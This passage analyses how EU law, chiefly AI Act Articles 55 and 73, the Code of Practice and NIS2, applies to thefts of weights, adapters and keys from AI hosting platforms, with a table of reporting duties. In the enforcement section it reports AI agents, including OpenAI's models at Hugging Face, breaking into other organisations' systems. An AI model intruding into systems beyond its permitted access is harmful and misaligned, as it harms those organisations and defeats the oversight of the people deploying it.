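Theft from a platform is hard to classify as an incident, which is the first condition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how a system performs, such as wrong classifications or unexpected behaviour. When intruders used stolen credentials to read images of driver's licences held by Uber, nobody reported a change in how any AI system behaved.

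The theft would also have to cause one of the four harms, and the third comes closest. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and a company that fails to secure personal data breaches an obligation meant to protect that right. However, the Bulgarian case shows that a theft alone doesn't prove such a failure. The draft's interpretation of this part of the definition is also narrow, and a breach would need to be reported only if it significantly interferes with people's rights "on a large scale". Most of the draft's examples concern discrimination. One concerns privacy, but the AI system itself causes the harm by inferring people's genetic risks from their pharmacy purchases and raising their insurance premiums.

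Harm to property fits even less well. According to the draft, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. The insurer's adapter would work just as well after somebody copied it, even if the copy destroyed its commercial value.

Data theft alone therefore doesn't normally count as a serious incident under this definition. A leak might count if the AI system itself caused it, for example if a high-risk hiring system began showing thousands of applicants' medical records to strangers.

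This reading could still change. The Commission should have issued its guidance by 2 August 2025, but it only opened a consultation on the draft on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). The draft also leaves for later how these reports fit with reports under the GDPR. It doesn't govern general-purpose models and refers to the Code for those, so a signatory may have to report stolen weights even though the Act's own list of harms doesn't mention them.

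### Enforcement so far

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and order changes. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so €15 million is the limit for any company with a turnover below

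€15 million / 0.03 = €500 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the Commission's earlier approach as very cooperative.

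The enforcement made public so far has concerned AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. After OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

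Euronews reported that by mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission questioned both companies about safety incidents in November. Neither account mentions a fine.

In both the Hugging Face and Fireworks cases, an intruder broke into a shared platform and reached datasets and credentials. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face intrusion reportable under the AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be. An AI model carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, so the duty to report would fall on OpenAI as the model's provider. Nobody has suggested that a model escaped from its developer and attacked Fireworks. The AI Act can therefore treat similar losses very differently, depending on who or what broke in.

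### Four parties and their duties

The developer of a closed frontier model has the most duties. Article 55 applies to it in full, and if it has signed the Code, it has to report unauthorised access to its weights within five days. These duties still apply when it rents machines, because Article 55 covers the model's physical infrastructure and makes no exception for what someone else owns. In practice, the developer has to impose its security requirements on the cloud company by contract, which it can probably do because it is a large customer.

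A model with published weights can also count as having systemic risk, since the Act's definition of a general-purpose model doesn't depend on how the developer releases it. The Code's security measures apply until anyone can download the weights, which makes sense because the weights can't be stolen after that. But the period before a first release is also when the legal duty is least certain, because the Act has an exception for research and development.

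The insurer, which fine-tunes an open model, is a different case. The Commission's guidelines for model providers use a computing threshold to decide when a company that modifies a model becomes a provider itself. The insurer's training run is so small that the exact figure hardly matters. Its 5,000 letters and replies amount to roughly 5 million tokens. If the training goes through them three times with a 70-billion-parameter model, it takes at most about

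6 × 70,000,000,000 × 15,000,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is about 1.6 million times less than the threshold for systemic risk. If the base model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the insurer's run would also take only about a millionth of the computing that went into the original.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says its approach lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The insurer therefore has no duty under Article 55 to protect its adapter or report its theft.

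The insurer could still have duties from December 2027, depending on how it uses the model. Drafting replies to claims letters is unlikely to be a high-risk use. But the draft guidance treats tools that set insurance premiums as high-risk, so if the insurer built one, it would have to meet Article 15 and report serious incidents under Article 73. If it used a high-risk system it had bought, it would have to inform the provider of a serious incident immediately, which means within 24 hours under the draft guidance.

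Fireworks has no security or reporting duty under these three articles as the host of the insurer's adapter. It would have one for a model with systemic risk that it developed and put on the market. The recital lists servers and data sets among the things to secure. On a shared platform the host largely controls these, but the model's provider has the duty to secure them. For an adapter like the insurer's, no provider has that duty either.

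高 reports that the AI Office has opened a complaints channel for companies that build products on general-purpose models and believe the provider isn't meeting its obligations, including those on cybersecurity. The insurer couldn't use this channel to complain about Fireworks' storage, because Fireworks is its host, not the provider of its base model.

### What general cybersecurity law adds

The EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law, fits what happened at Fireworks more closely. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. Stealing weights, datasets or keys compromises the confidentiality of data, so it counts as an incident even if every model keeps working normally and no personal data is involved.

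NIS2 applies to companies that qualify as "essential" or "important" entities in certain sectors, including digital infrastructure. Platforms that qualify must report significant incidents, while those that don't have no reporting duty under the directive. One of the tests of significance is whether an incident has caused, or could cause, severe disruption of the service. A theft that doesn't disrupt the service may not meet that test.

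NIS2 requires a covered company to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within a month of the notification. If these deadlines had applied to the first Fireworks break-in from its discovery on 6 October, the warning would have been due on 7 October and the notification on 9 October. If Fireworks had sent the notification that day, the final report would have been due on 9 November. Fireworks published its first bulletin on 9 October and its fuller update on 9 November, so NIS2 would mainly have added the early warning. However, the reports would have gone to a public authority or national response team, and a customer like Uber needs to hear directly from the company.

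The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also requires financial companies to report major incidents affecting their information technology. The insurer may therefore have to report a theft at its AI platform to its financial regulator, even though the AI Act imposes no duty on it.

Since 11 September 2026, makers of software and hardware have also had to report severe security incidents and any flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. This requirement fits flaws like those in Nvidia's container toolkit better than theft with valid credentials, which exploits no flaw in a product.

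### Should hosting platforms have to protect weights?

The main reason to extend Article 55's security duty to hosts is that they control the machines. A frontier developer can negotiate inspections and warning times with its cloud company, but the insurer has to accept a platform's standard terms and can't see how the platform stores its adapter. Securing one platform would also protect thousands of customers, which would be cheaper than having each customer check it separately.

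One argument against a general rule for hosts is that the existing duty is meant to prevent systemic risk, and the theft of an adapter for an open model hardly adds to that risk. A platform that hosts a model with systemic risk usually works for a developer that already has the duty. A general rule would therefore mostly protect commercial secrets, and customers would pay for it through higher prices.

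Supervision would also be difficult. The experts who led the Code's drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to have systemic-risk duties, yet they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole staff implementing the Act to 200. Adding every hosting platform would leave far fewer staff per company.

The known losses at Cursor, Uber and Notion also weaken the case for a rule about weights, because they came from keys and stored data.

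A duty to warn customers quickly, regardless of what the intruders reached, would fit the evidence better. The GDPR already requires the platform to warn customers, but only about breaches of personal data, and it sets no deadline in hours. A 24-hour deadline might have been too late to protect the files that intruders read at Uber, but it would have given Uber and other customers an earlier chance to disable the keys they had given Fireworks.

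### Security and reporting duties under EU law

| Party | Law | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a model with systemic risk, closed or open | AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Without undue delay |
| The same provider, if it has signed the Code | Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including unauthorised access to weights | 5 days |
| The same provider, if it has signed the Code | Code of Practice | Disruption of critical infrastructure; death; other serious harm | 2 days; 10 days; 15 days |
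| Provider of a high-risk system | AI Act, Article 73 (most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028) | Serious incident linked to the system | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Company using another provider's high-risk system | AI Act, Article 26 | Serious incident | Immediately, to the provider; 24 hours in the draft guidance |
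| Customer that fine-tunes an open model on a small scale | AI Act, Article 55 | None | None |
| Platform that only hosts the model | AI Act, Articles 15, 55 and 73 | None | None |
| Platform that qualifies as an essential or important entity | NIS2 | Significant incident, which can include data theft | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, one more month for the final report |
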